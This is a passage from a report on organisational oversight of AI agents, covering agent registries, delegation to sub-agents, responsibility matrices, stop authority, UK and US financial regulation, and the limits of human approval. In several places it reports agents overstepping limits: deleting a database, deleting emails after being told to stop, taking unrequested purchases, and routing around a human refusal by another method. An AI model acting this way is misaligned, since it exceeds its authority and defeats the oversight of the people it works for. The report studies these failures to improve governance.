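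The permissions may also be wrong. People prefer to give instructions in ordinary language, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate these into exact rules for the user to check. In their example, a user lets an agent work on a project's folders but not the financial ones, and the model lists which folders that means. It might overlook a folder of invoices with an uninformative name, and the user might not notice. South and colleagues acknowledge both risks and leave testing the translations to future work. They recommend relying mainly on fixed limits on files, tools and accounts, which hold even if someone tricks the model.

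Any limit also depends on whether the service that receives the token enforces it. PocketOS's founder created a token to manage web domains, but Railway accepted it for deleting a database. Finally, the signature identifies the user who delegated the task, who may not be the agent's accountable owner. If several of the retailer's staff delegate tasks to the same agent, the tokens show who delegated each task, but the retailer still needs its registry to identify the agent's accountable owner.

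### Shared accounts, sub-agents and shared agents

Companies have long let several programs share a service account, a login that belongs to no particular person. If the refund agent shares one with an agent that prints return labels, nobody can tell from the payment log which one paid the £180. The owner also cannot cut off one agent without stopping the other. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that several agents share or that never change. Giving each agent its own key is a simple but tedious remedy.

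Agents that create other agents are harder to control. Suppose the refund agent starts a sub-agent to check a parcel's tracking history. The sub-agent needs only read access to one record for a few minutes, but if it receives the refund agent's own credentials, it can also pay refunds. *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses that recording a delegation chain does not narrow the authority that passes along it. The sub-agent could therefore have full payment powers even if the delegation were recorded perfectly.

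*Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes two ways to narrow the access an agent passes to a sub-agent. The agent can ask a central server for a weaker token, which takes time but makes the token easier to cancel. Or it can make a weaker copy of its own token without contacting anyone, which is faster but leaves no reliable way to cancel every copy. Capping the number of times a sub-agent can use a token limits the damage if cancellation comes late. According to *AI Identity* (2026), as of April 2026 no standard ready for general use let every service along a chain of agents trace it back to the person who started it. An owner who cannot trace or cancel sub-agents can forbid the agent to create them, which would be a small loss for a refund agent.

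An agent that serves several people at once may show some of them information that only others are allowed to see. In the whitepaper's example, a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a group chat. Because the officer is allowed to see everyone's salary, the agent can look up salaries and post them to colleagues who are not allowed to see them. A safe agent would use only information that everyone in the chat is allowed to see, but a single junior member would then limit the answers everyone gets. There is no standard method for working out what a whole group is allowed to see.

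Shared agents are also harder to shut down. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA, in which a shared agent stays accessible as long as one independent authorisation remains valid. This stops one user's departure from disrupting everyone else's work. But withdrawing one person's authorisation may not stop the agent, so the owner needs a separate way to shut it down.

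### Agents from a supplier who reveals little

If the retailer bought its refund agent, the owner may not know what data it stores, which model it runs on or when the supplier changes it. IMDA advises deployers to ask suppliers to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data, and to provide technical features such as an identity for each agent and logs of the tools it used. A deployer that cannot get these should consider another product, build its own or give the agent less to do.

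The last option needs no cooperation from the supplier. The retailer can keep the bank details out of the agent's reach, enforce the £100 limit in its own payment system and cancel the agent's key. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, likewise confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that software by default, partly because suppliers may not have tested actions across platforms. Confinement makes an agent less useful, since one that cannot reach the payment system can only recommend a refund. It also does not improve the agent's decisions, so the owner of an opaque agent should accept only as much risk as the retailer's own limits can contain.

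### The refund agent's entry, and a change of owner

The retailer's registry might describe its agent as follows. The names and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | refund-agent-01, with its own key |
| Purpose | Decide and pay refunds under the returns policy |
| Excluded uses | Discounts, goodwill payments, credit decisions |
| Accountable owner | Anna Reid, head of customer service, from 12 January |
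| Deputy | Tom Ellis, returns manager |
| Technical lead | Priya Nair, payments engineer |
| Acts for | The retailer when paying; a named employee when looking up orders for them |
| Can read | Orders, return dates, customers' messages |
| Can pay | Up to £100 a refund and £4,000 a day without approval |
| Sub-agents | Not allowed |
| Supplier | Name and contact, model in use, date of last change |
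| Risk accepted | Expected loss of £400 a month; Reid, 12 January |
| Permissions end | 30 April, unless the owner renews them |
| Status | Live |

On 1 April Reid moves to a new job running the company's shops. The refund agent keeps working, and without a handover it would soon be orphaned, meaning it would have no active owner. Microsoft offers a search for orphaned agents that looks for owners with disabled accounts, but it would miss Reid's agent because her account is still active. Entra also has a built-in rule that passes a sponsor's agents to the sponsor's manager, but *Control 2.26*, a third-party guide, describes it as applying when the sponsor leaves the organisation, so it may not cover an internal move like Reid's.

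When a sponsor changes roles or leaves, a company can have Microsoft's software email the sponsor's manager and any co-sponsors, and transfer the agents to the manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without the emails, a departing sponsor's agents are transferred silently. The registry would then show an owner who might not know that the agent exists. A new owner should have to accept the agent explicitly.

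Ellis takes over Reid's old job. Before taking on the agent, he reads the entry, checks the recent losses with Nair and decides whether he too can accept losses of £400 a month. He can approve refunds only up to £50, so the agent's limit falls to £50 until the finance director raises his. The agent keeps its identity and key, and its records continue unbroken. If it had used Reid's login, it might have stopped working when the IT department changed her access, or gained access to the shops' systems when she did.

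If nobody accepts the agent, its permissions end on 30 April and employees go back to paying refunds by hand. This safeguard works only if a person has to renew the permissions. Keys that are replaced automatically every few minutes protect well against theft, but they would let a forgotten agent run for years.

If the retailer decides to retire the agent instead, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends deleting the agent's identity, removing it from every system that grants it access, and transferring or deleting any data the agent holds. Cancelling only the current key would not be enough, because other systems might still recognise the identity and accept a new key.

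The registry should keep Reid's entry after she leaves. If someone discovers in May that a refund from 20 March was undeserved, the finance director can ask Reid why the limit failed, and Ellis what he has done about it since.

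## How should oversight be divided between teams?

Tom Ellis, the refund agent's new owner, has to answer for what it does, but he also runs a department. He cannot check every refund, watch for stolen keys or be on call every night in case the agent fails. Other teams have to do much of this work, and the retailer has to decide which team does what.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, wants them to settle this before they connect an agent to real systems or data. The NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), a blog post that New Business reprinted, lists five questions:

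- Who owns the agent?
- Who approves its access?
- Who monitors its behaviour?
- Who reviews incidents?
- Who can stop it?

The post summarises the joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published the same month. It adds that the people named should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene".

An organisation could name the same person in answer to all five questions, as PocketOS would probably have named Jer Crane. The NCSC does not specify which answers have to differ, but two combinations are risky. If Ellis owns the agent and also approves its access, nobody can refuse his access requests. If he owns it and reviews its incidents, he is judging his own decisions. He can safely hold the power to stop the agent, because stopping an agent rarely does as much damage as letting a faulty one run.

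The questions also omit whom these people answer to, so a company could fill in all five names and still have no forum, in Bovens's sense, to question them.

### Roles across the agent's life

Singapore's IMDA suggests dividing responsibility for an agent between four groups. Key decision makers, such as board members and department heads, set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data and the procedure for escalating problems. Engineers and others on the product teams design, build and test the agent, monitor it after release and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams set minimum safeguards, attack the agent to find its weaknesses, and respond to incidents. Users follow the rules, attend training and report faults.

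This arrangement covers the agent from planning to daily use and answers most of the NCSC's questions. Product teams monitor the agent, and cybersecurity teams handle incidents. It is less clear who approves access, since the decision makers limit the data and the cybersecurity team sets the safeguards. Nobody on the list is responsible for stopping the agent. The list also omits lawyers, finance staff and auditors, and the product team monitors its own work. IMDA offers the list only as an illustration, so a company that adopts it should fill these gaps.

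IMDA's case study of PwC Singapore gives a more specific division. PwC's system uses three agents, working mostly in sequence, to draft research and analysis for internal reports. Four parties share the work:

- The use case owner confirms that the system meets a real business need and makes sure that people oversee it.
- The technology risk management team advises on controls, access rights and data sources.
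- The AI Factory, PwC's in-house development team, builds the system, sets its guardrails and monitors it.
- The employees who use the system check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

PwC also made the AI Factory responsible for noticing when the underlying model changes and for managing the update. This task is easy to overlook because the model can change without anyone at the company altering the system.

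The case study does not identify who has the final say over access, who reviews incidents or who may switch the system off. This is a small problem for a system that writes drafts, because an employee reads each draft first and can discard a bad one. But the refund agent pays most refunds before anyone has looked at them, so if the retailer copied PwC's arrangement, it would also have to decide who may stop the payments.

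### Operations, risk staff and auditors

Many large companies divide oversight between teams by how independent they are of the work. The usual scheme is the three lines of defence, which the Institute of Internal Auditors has published in several versions. Operational managers run the business and manage its risks. Risk and compliance staff help them, but also monitor and challenge them. Internal audit checks both groups and reports to the board. The scheme became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it.

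*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how companies that develop AI, such as OpenAI and Google, could divide risk management into three parts. The managers of each product or research project would handle its risks, and responsibility would rise through their superiors to one executive. Schuett advises against splitting that responsibility between several executives because doing so dilutes it. Internal auditors would look for weaknesses in the company's policies, commission outside tests and check whether the three-part division was working.

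Lawyers can belong to either of the first two groups. Schuett counts them as operations if they decide what the company does to comply with the law, and as risk and compliance staff if they only advise. By the same test, the retailer's security staff make an operational decision when they approve the refund agent's access to the order system, so somebody outside their team should check that decision from time to time.

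Schuett thinks one of the best arguments for the scheme is that internal auditors can find documented safeguards that do not work. Schuett also expects the scheme to expose gaps, such as a risk that two teams each wrongly believe the other is handling. But adding teams can create such gaps too. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, two scholars of financial regulation, who warn that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

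Arndorfer and Minto observed that companies have often rewarded operational staff for profit over caution, that risk staff can be too close to operational staff, and that both risk staff and auditors may lack the skill to challenge what they see. Zhivitskaya added that risk staff may not realise that they see only what operational staff choose to show them. At the retailer, this would happen if Ellis's department picked the refunds for a compliance officer to examine. The officer should draw the sample directly from the payment records.

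Schuett found no good studies of whether the three lines reduce risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though their perceptions may be wrong. Schuett still finds it plausible that the scheme can work, and thinks its success depends mostly on how a company carries it out. That is reasonable, but it makes the scheme hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on poor execution.

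### One accountable person for each decision

IMDA's groups and the three lines both give each team a broad area of work. A responsibility matrix is more detailed, because it lists the decisions one by one. In the common version, known as RACI, each team gets one of four letters for each decision:

- **R (responsible):** does the work
- **A (accountable):** answers for the result
- **C (consulted):** gives an opinion beforehand
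- **I (informed):** hears about it afterwards

Several teams can share the work, but each row in the matrix below has exactly one A, which stands for a named person, not a department. The A under customer service is Ellis, and the A under finance is the finance director. A dash means the team has no part in the decision.

| Decision or task | Customer service | Product | Engineering | Security | Legal | Finance | Internal audit |
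|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a new use | A | R | C | C | C | C | I |
| Give the agent access to another system | C | C | R | A | C | I | I |
| Raise its payment limit | C | I | R | C | – | A | I |
| Test a change of model or instructions | C | A | R | C | – | – | – |
| Check whether its refunds were deserved | A, R | C | – | – | C | I | – |
| Match its refunds to the bank records | I | – | – | – | – | A, R | – |
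| Watch for misuse of its key | I | – | C | A, R | – | – | – |
| Review an incident | C | R | R | R | C | A | I |
| Notify customers or regulators | R | – | C | C | A | I | I |
| Make sure that people can stop it | A | – | R | R | – | R | I |
| Restart it | A | C | R | C | C | C | I |
| Check that the other teams do all this | C | C | C | C | C | C | A, R |

The row most likely to be left out is the one about whether refunds were deserved. Suppose the agent starts paying £90 refunds for goods that customers returned too late. Engineering gets no alerts because no payment has failed. Security sees the right key in use from the right place. Finance finds a refund record for every payment that left the bank. All three teams are monitoring the agent, and each has good reason to report that it is working. Customer service might assume that finance would notice undeserved refunds, while finance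 might assume that customer service had checked them against the returns policy. The retailer avoids this by making Ellis accountable for a regular check of paid refunds.

A similar misunderstanding can arise when the supplier changes the model. Product managers may expect the engineers to test the new version because the work is technical, while the engineers may expect the product managers to do it because the retailer's own code has not changed. In the matrix, a product manager must make sure the test happens, and the engineers run it.

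Teams can also miss an incident when it looks like a routine complaint. Security investigates intrusions and customer service handles complaints, so if the agent wrongly refuses to refund faulty goods, a customer service clerk may settle the matter without telling anyone. Ten such complaints in a week could mean that the agent has a fault. Somebody has to decide how many complaints count as an incident, and the finance director, who answers for incident reviews, is the natural choice.

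The finance director also approves increases in the payment limit, and so should not lead the review of an incident that an increase made worse. In that case the chief executive could appoint someone else to lead it. Internal audit could examine the review afterwards, but it should not run the agent or set its limits, because it would then have to audit its own work.

A matrix cannot express every power a team needs. A C, for "consulted", gives the lawyers the right to be asked about a new use, but not the right to forbid it. If the retailer wants them to have a veto, it has to write that down separately. It also has to tell people what their letters mean and give them time for the work, or the matrix won't match what they actually do.

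Nor can the matrix settle who was to blame for a mistake. It determines only who must explain it.

### Who can stop the agent

One person should be accountable for making sure the agent can be stopped, but several people should be able to stop it. If only Ellis had the authority to stop it, a fault that began on a Friday night might continue until he checked his messages.

AISI's incident shows why it helps to give people outside the project the power to stop an evaluation, because the institute's security team noticed the trouble when nobody was monitoring the evaluation. But outsiders also have to recognise a serious warning. After an early alert at OpenAI, for example, on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the company's evaluation.

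How sure should someone be before stopping an agent? The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that an engineer sees a strange pattern of refunds at midnight. If the agent is faulty, it could lose another £4,000, its daily cap, before Ellis arrives. If it is working properly, a needless stop costs £200 in overtime and delayed refunds. Stopping it is worthwhile if

probability of a fault × £4,000 > £200

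or whenever the probability is above 5%. The engineer should therefore stop the agent even if it is probably working.

Many engineers would hesitate to stop the agent, because they would have to explain a needless stop in the morning, while the retailer would bear the loss from a fault. To meet the NCSC's demand that people be "incentivised" to intervene, the retailer could promise not to penalise anyone who stops the agent in good faith. Managers would have to keep that promise the first time someone stopped it needlessly.

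Stopping an agent is riskier when it is halfway through moving a database, because an abrupt stop could leave both the old and new copies incomplete. People with the authority to stop such an agent need to know how to pause it safely.

They also need the technical means. After the summer's testing incidents, the NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC asks organisations to name who is responsible for an agent's operations and to be able to halt the agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and to the model. At the retailer, engineers can shut down the program, security can cancel the agent's key, and finance can block payments from its account. Each of these switches should work without the others, in case a team is unreachable or the agent has interfered with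 another switch.

Restarting an agent is less urgent than stopping it and should be harder. Ellis is accountable for the decision, but the team that stopped the agent should also have to agree, since it knows why it did so. Microsoft's rules similarly let sponsors disable an agent but not turn it back on.

### What financial regulators require

Financial companies in the UK have to name the people who answer for each part of the business. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take the steps that, in the words of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they "may reasonably be expected to take" to prevent breaches or stop them continuing. The manager does not have to do the work in person. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi explain in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that managers must be able to show they took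 reasonable steps. This closely fits Bovens's definition of accountability, with the regulator as the forum.

The regime is older than AI agents, and there has been some doubt about how it applies to them. In January 2026 a committee of MPs called for guidance on individual accountability for AI by the end of the year, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. In July the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial companies, published a review led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executives. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports that the review proposed no separate rulebook for AI and found that the overall framework "remains sound".

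Mills was less confident about agents that work alone. In the foreword to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, he wrote that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well" with the current framework. Health & Protection quoted him explaining that the rules were designed for decisions people make and approve, with clear lines of accountability to named individuals.

In October, the FCA followed the review with examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that they did little to clarify what the regulator expected, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). The regulator then published its expectations for agents on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). These expectations leave the regulatory duties with the firm and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic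 AI* (2026) reported. Technology companies could also come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, make payments or take investment decisions for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

So a British bank must have a manager responsible for its agents. It is harder to tell which steps were reasonable when nobody could have predicted the agent's particular mistake. By Thompson's standard, the manager should still have prepared for the probable kinds of mistake. A bank that let an agent make payments without a daily cap would struggle to defend that choice, even if the fault that emptied the account was new.

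American banks have long followed guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty mathematical model. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 version, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It therefore does not oblige any American bank to have an agent independently validated.

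In the same footnote, the regulators tell banks to rely on their own risk management for systems that the guidance does not cover. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to work out the rules for agents themselves. The OCC, which supervises national banks, said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of agents. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) noted that the request was still only planned in July 2026.

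The guidance is still a useful source of ideas for overseeing an agent. It calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get it changed. At the retailer, a product manager's deputy may understand the refund agent well but is not independent of it, while a junior security analyst may be independent but unable to delay a launch. The retailer should look for a reviewer who meets all three conditions, and may have to hire one from outside.

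### A central team or local ones

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has extended its technical standard on AI for government bodies to cover agents. The agency warns about uncontrolled deployments and unclear accountability. It asks government bodies to establish who may make which decisions, prevent inconsistent deployments across the organisation, and be able to shut agents down quickly. It also suggests letting agents run by themselves while people observe and intervene when needed. A single department cannot make the whole organisation consistent, so these aims require at least some central oversight.

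A central team can see problems that no local team could. Suppose the retailer's marketing department has its own agent, which sends vouchers to unhappy customers. A customer complains about a late parcel, the refund agent returns the £30 delivery charge, and the marketing agent sends a £30 voucher. Each agent has followed its policy, so neither owner would find anything wrong. Only someone who can see both agents' records will notice that the retailer has compensated the customer twice.

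Central teams can also hire specialists that a small department could not justify, and they have no sales target that depends on the agent. But they know less about the work. A security specialist at head office can tell that the refund agent used the right key, but may not know whether a damaged coat qualified for a refund, which Ellis's staff could tell at once.

The retailer can split the work according to that difference in knowledge. A central team would keep the registry, set the minimum safeguards, look for patterns across agents and hold stop authority over all of them. Each department would own its agents, decide what they are for and check whether they do the job properly. The main danger is that departments will assume the central team is watching their agents' decisions, when it is only watching the agents' keys and network traffic. The retailer can reduce this danger by giving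 each check its own row in the matrix, as with the refund agent.

Small companies have less choice in how they divide oversight. At a firm the size of PocketOS, one person may have to own the agent, approve its access and monitor it. The founder could still ask an outside engineer to review what the agent's keys permit. At PocketOS, such a review would have been a cheap way to find the dangerous token.

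### Independent review and speed

Product teams often dislike independent review because they have to wait for it. Suppose the retailer's departments make 30 changes a week to their agents and a central team can review ten. After ten weeks, 200 changes are waiting, and a new request will wait 20 weeks for review. Few departments would wait that long. Some would make the change without telling anyone, and the central team would then know less about the agents than before.

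Hiring more reviewers would help, but the retailer could also send them fewer changes. If only eight of the 30 changes give an agent more access, raise a limit or replace its model, the team can review all eight within the week and let the departments handle the rest. IMDA recommends defining in advance which changes trigger a review, since a change to one agent can affect others connected to it. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it needs review. Replacing "may refuse" with "must refuse" in the refund agent's instructions alters one word but could cause the agent to deny refunds to hundreds of customers.

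Reviews can also come too late to be useful. Schuett reports that this is a common complaint about internal audit in other industries, and that auditors sometimes side with the managers they are supposed to monitor. Auditors who examine the refund agent once a year cannot prevent this week's mistakes, but they are better placed to find out whether the weekly checks take place. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, auditors likewise assess how rigorous the validation is and leave the validation itself to others.

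The Federal Reserve and its partners expect banks to validate a model before they first use it, but accept that an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

The retailer could do the same if its supplier releases a better model just before the January rush of returns. It might let the new version pay refunds of up to £20 each and £500 a day while the review continues, with employees handling the rest. Even if the new version performed badly, its mistakes would cost at most £1,000 over a weekend. The product team could launch the new version, and the reviewers could examine real refunds before deciding whether to restore the old limit.

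## How much can human approval of agent actions achieve?

However the retailer divides oversight, any refund above £100 goes to one employee, who reads the agent's request and clicks "approve" or "reject". Whether this prevents mistakes depends on how many requests the employee gets, what information each request includes, and whether a rejection stops the payment.

### Before, during or after the action

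People can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards. Only approval can reliably stop a single fast action. Nobody watching the PocketOS agent could have interrupted it, because it deleted the database with one request. Watching suits longer tasks, such as rewriting a program, where a person may notice a mistake early. Reviewing afterwards can't prevent a mistake, but the reviewer can take time, compare many cases and undo any reversible actions.

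People tend to move from approving an agent's actions to watching it work as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how people use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they were actively monitoring it. This is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These users were paying attention, but they might still have missed a dangerous command.

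Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69% interrupted or redirected agents as they worked and 52% checked the result at the end, but 40% sometimes let agents run with little monitoring. Many combined several methods.

### How attention fades

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has usually been right. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always correct. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students with only the instruments. They also often followed the aid's wrong advice when the instruments contradicted it.

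A related problem is approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests because there are so many. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In their survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People may well overstate their diligence, so the true figures could be worse.

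Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rates alone do not show that users were careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

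Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode had missed, so adding human approval to auto mode would have raised the total only to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default for many customers. Even so, such a large gap is hard to dismiss.

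Some users avoid approvals. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval requests did not explain what the action would do.

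### Requests that people can judge

Fatigue is only part of the problem, since Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action accepted 40% of these unrequested actions. They spent less than two and a half minutes in total on their decisions, so they had little time to get tired.

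Some may have liked the extra help. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The 40% may therefore include deliberate approvals as well as careless ones.

Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions they had not requested. Yan found that this group blocked fewer unrequested actions overall than the people who decided on each action individually.

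A request can also look harmless because the danger lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals the mistake.

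They tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

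Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals, but reviewers took twice as long and rejected slightly more legitimate requests. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions after two practice rounds, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last through a week of approvals.

IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language. For a database backup, it states where it will save the copy and that the original will stay unchanged.

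Such an explanation helps only if it is true. An agent that has misunderstood a command may describe it wrongly, and the reviewer may approve the command based on that description. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by taking the facts from a separate record of the agent's tool calls. But their monitor detected only 89% of 120 violations in a technical test, so some dangerous requests would still reach the reviewer without a proper warning.

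People may also judge a whole plan better than a series of steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, though users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

### Asking less often

If a careful decision takes 30 seconds, approving 1,000 actions takes 8.3 hours without breaks, which is more than a normal working day. An organisation can save time by requiring approval only for actions that are irreversible or could do serious damage. IMDA suggests also requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database it does not normally use.

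Dayos, a business-automation company based in Singapore, applied this idea to an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Before launch, it scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether people could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does | What people do |
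|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves the request with the user | Audit a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to accounting categories | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix | An engineer approves the fix before it runs |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing | Do the work themselves |

With the same split, people would approve only 300 of 1,000 actions, which would take 2.5 hours at 30 seconds each. They would also have to do the 100 most dangerous actions themselves and audit a sample of the 600 easiest. Thirty seconds may be too short for Dayos's middle tier, where an engineer has to judge a diagnosis. At five minutes each, 300 approvals would take 25 hours, more than a full day's work for three people.

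IMDA's case study reports that the new system saved Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rates. It describes every action in the lowest tier as reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent should not have granted, but the person may already have read confidential files. Two weeks is also a long time for such a mistake to go unnoticed.

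Tencent's CodeBuddy instead bases its approval rules on the type of action. It can read files without approval, but it must request approval before it edits them, runs commands or contacts outside services. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, whereas permission to run a command can be permanent. These lasting permissions reduce the number of requests, but one hasty click can authorise the same command for months. As a partial remedy, CodeBuddy requests approval again if a command looks suspicious, even when it resembles one the user has already approved.

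How much time an organisation saves by requiring approval only for irreversible actions depends on what its agents do. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of almost a million agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 actions would need eight approvals, or four minutes of work at 30 seconds each. But the estimate relies on an AI model's classifications, and nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. A company whose agents mostly send emails or money would need many more approvals.

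*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones and sending the rest to a person for approval. This makes the sorting itself a safeguard, because the approver will never see a dangerous action that someone has put in the "allow" group. Sorting actions one at a time also misses harm that accumulates, such as many undeserved £90 refunds over a weekend.

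An automated check can help decide which actions need human approval, but it makes mistakes too. Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the check missed 17% of them. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it let 11% of the dangerous commands through in the larger experiment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

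### Making a rejection count

Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. As with Replit's code freeze, nothing enforced the instruction. The email service could have blocked any deletion that lacked a separate record of her approval.

The retailer's payment system should enforce the £100 limit and also tie each approval to a particular customer, order and amount, so that the agent cannot use approval for one refund to pay another. Governance executives seem to want this kind of protection. In a survey of 370 of them, Elsayed and Jones found that 80% rated automatic blocking of agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical.

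Blocking one action does not necessarily stop an agent from getting the same result another way. A practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, a coding agent stopped asking and continued the work by another method. The practitioner could not tell whether the new method respected the earlier refusals. If an employee rejects a £180 refund, a refund agent might try two payments of £90. The payment system should therefore check the total for each order as well as each payment.

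The system also needs a rule for approval requests that nobody answers. IMDA recommends refusing by default when no approver is reachable, or when the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. Claude Code's auto mode asks the user to step in after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If Claude Code is running without a user to ask, the process ends instead.

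Refusal can also do harm, because a customer with faulty goods is still owed a refund when the approver is ill. Unanswered requests should go to a deputy, or they will pile up overnight and the approver will have to hurry through them in the morning.

### Is the approver paying attention?

IMDA suggests tracking two figures. The override rate is how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, and the response time is how long they take to decide. A very low override rate may mean that people are approving everything without reading it, but it may also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If reviewers never reject a good request, then:

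override rate = share of requests that are wrong × share of wrong requests that the reviewer catches

Suppose the retailer's approver rejects ten requests out of 1,000, an override rate of 1%. The rate would be the same whether the agent made ten mistakes and the approver caught them all, or it made 50 and the approver caught only one in five, letting 40 wrong payments through.

Response times help a little in judging whether an approver read the evidence. Nobody can read a page of it in two seconds, but an experienced employee may need only ten seconds for a simple refund. A long response time may just mean that the approver was interrupted.

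The retailer can distinguish the two cases by planting requests that it knows are wrong, as Anthropic did in its experiment. If the approver catches 48 out of 50, the low override rate probably reflects a good agent. If the approver catches only ten, the catch rate is about 20%, and the agent's real error rate is about 1% ÷ 20%, or 5%. With only 50 tests, the real error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%.

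The planted test requests must resemble the agent's real mistakes. A request for an absurd £9,000 refund would not reveal whether the approver checks return dates. The payment system must also recognise the tests so that it never pays them. Employees should know that tests take place, but not when.

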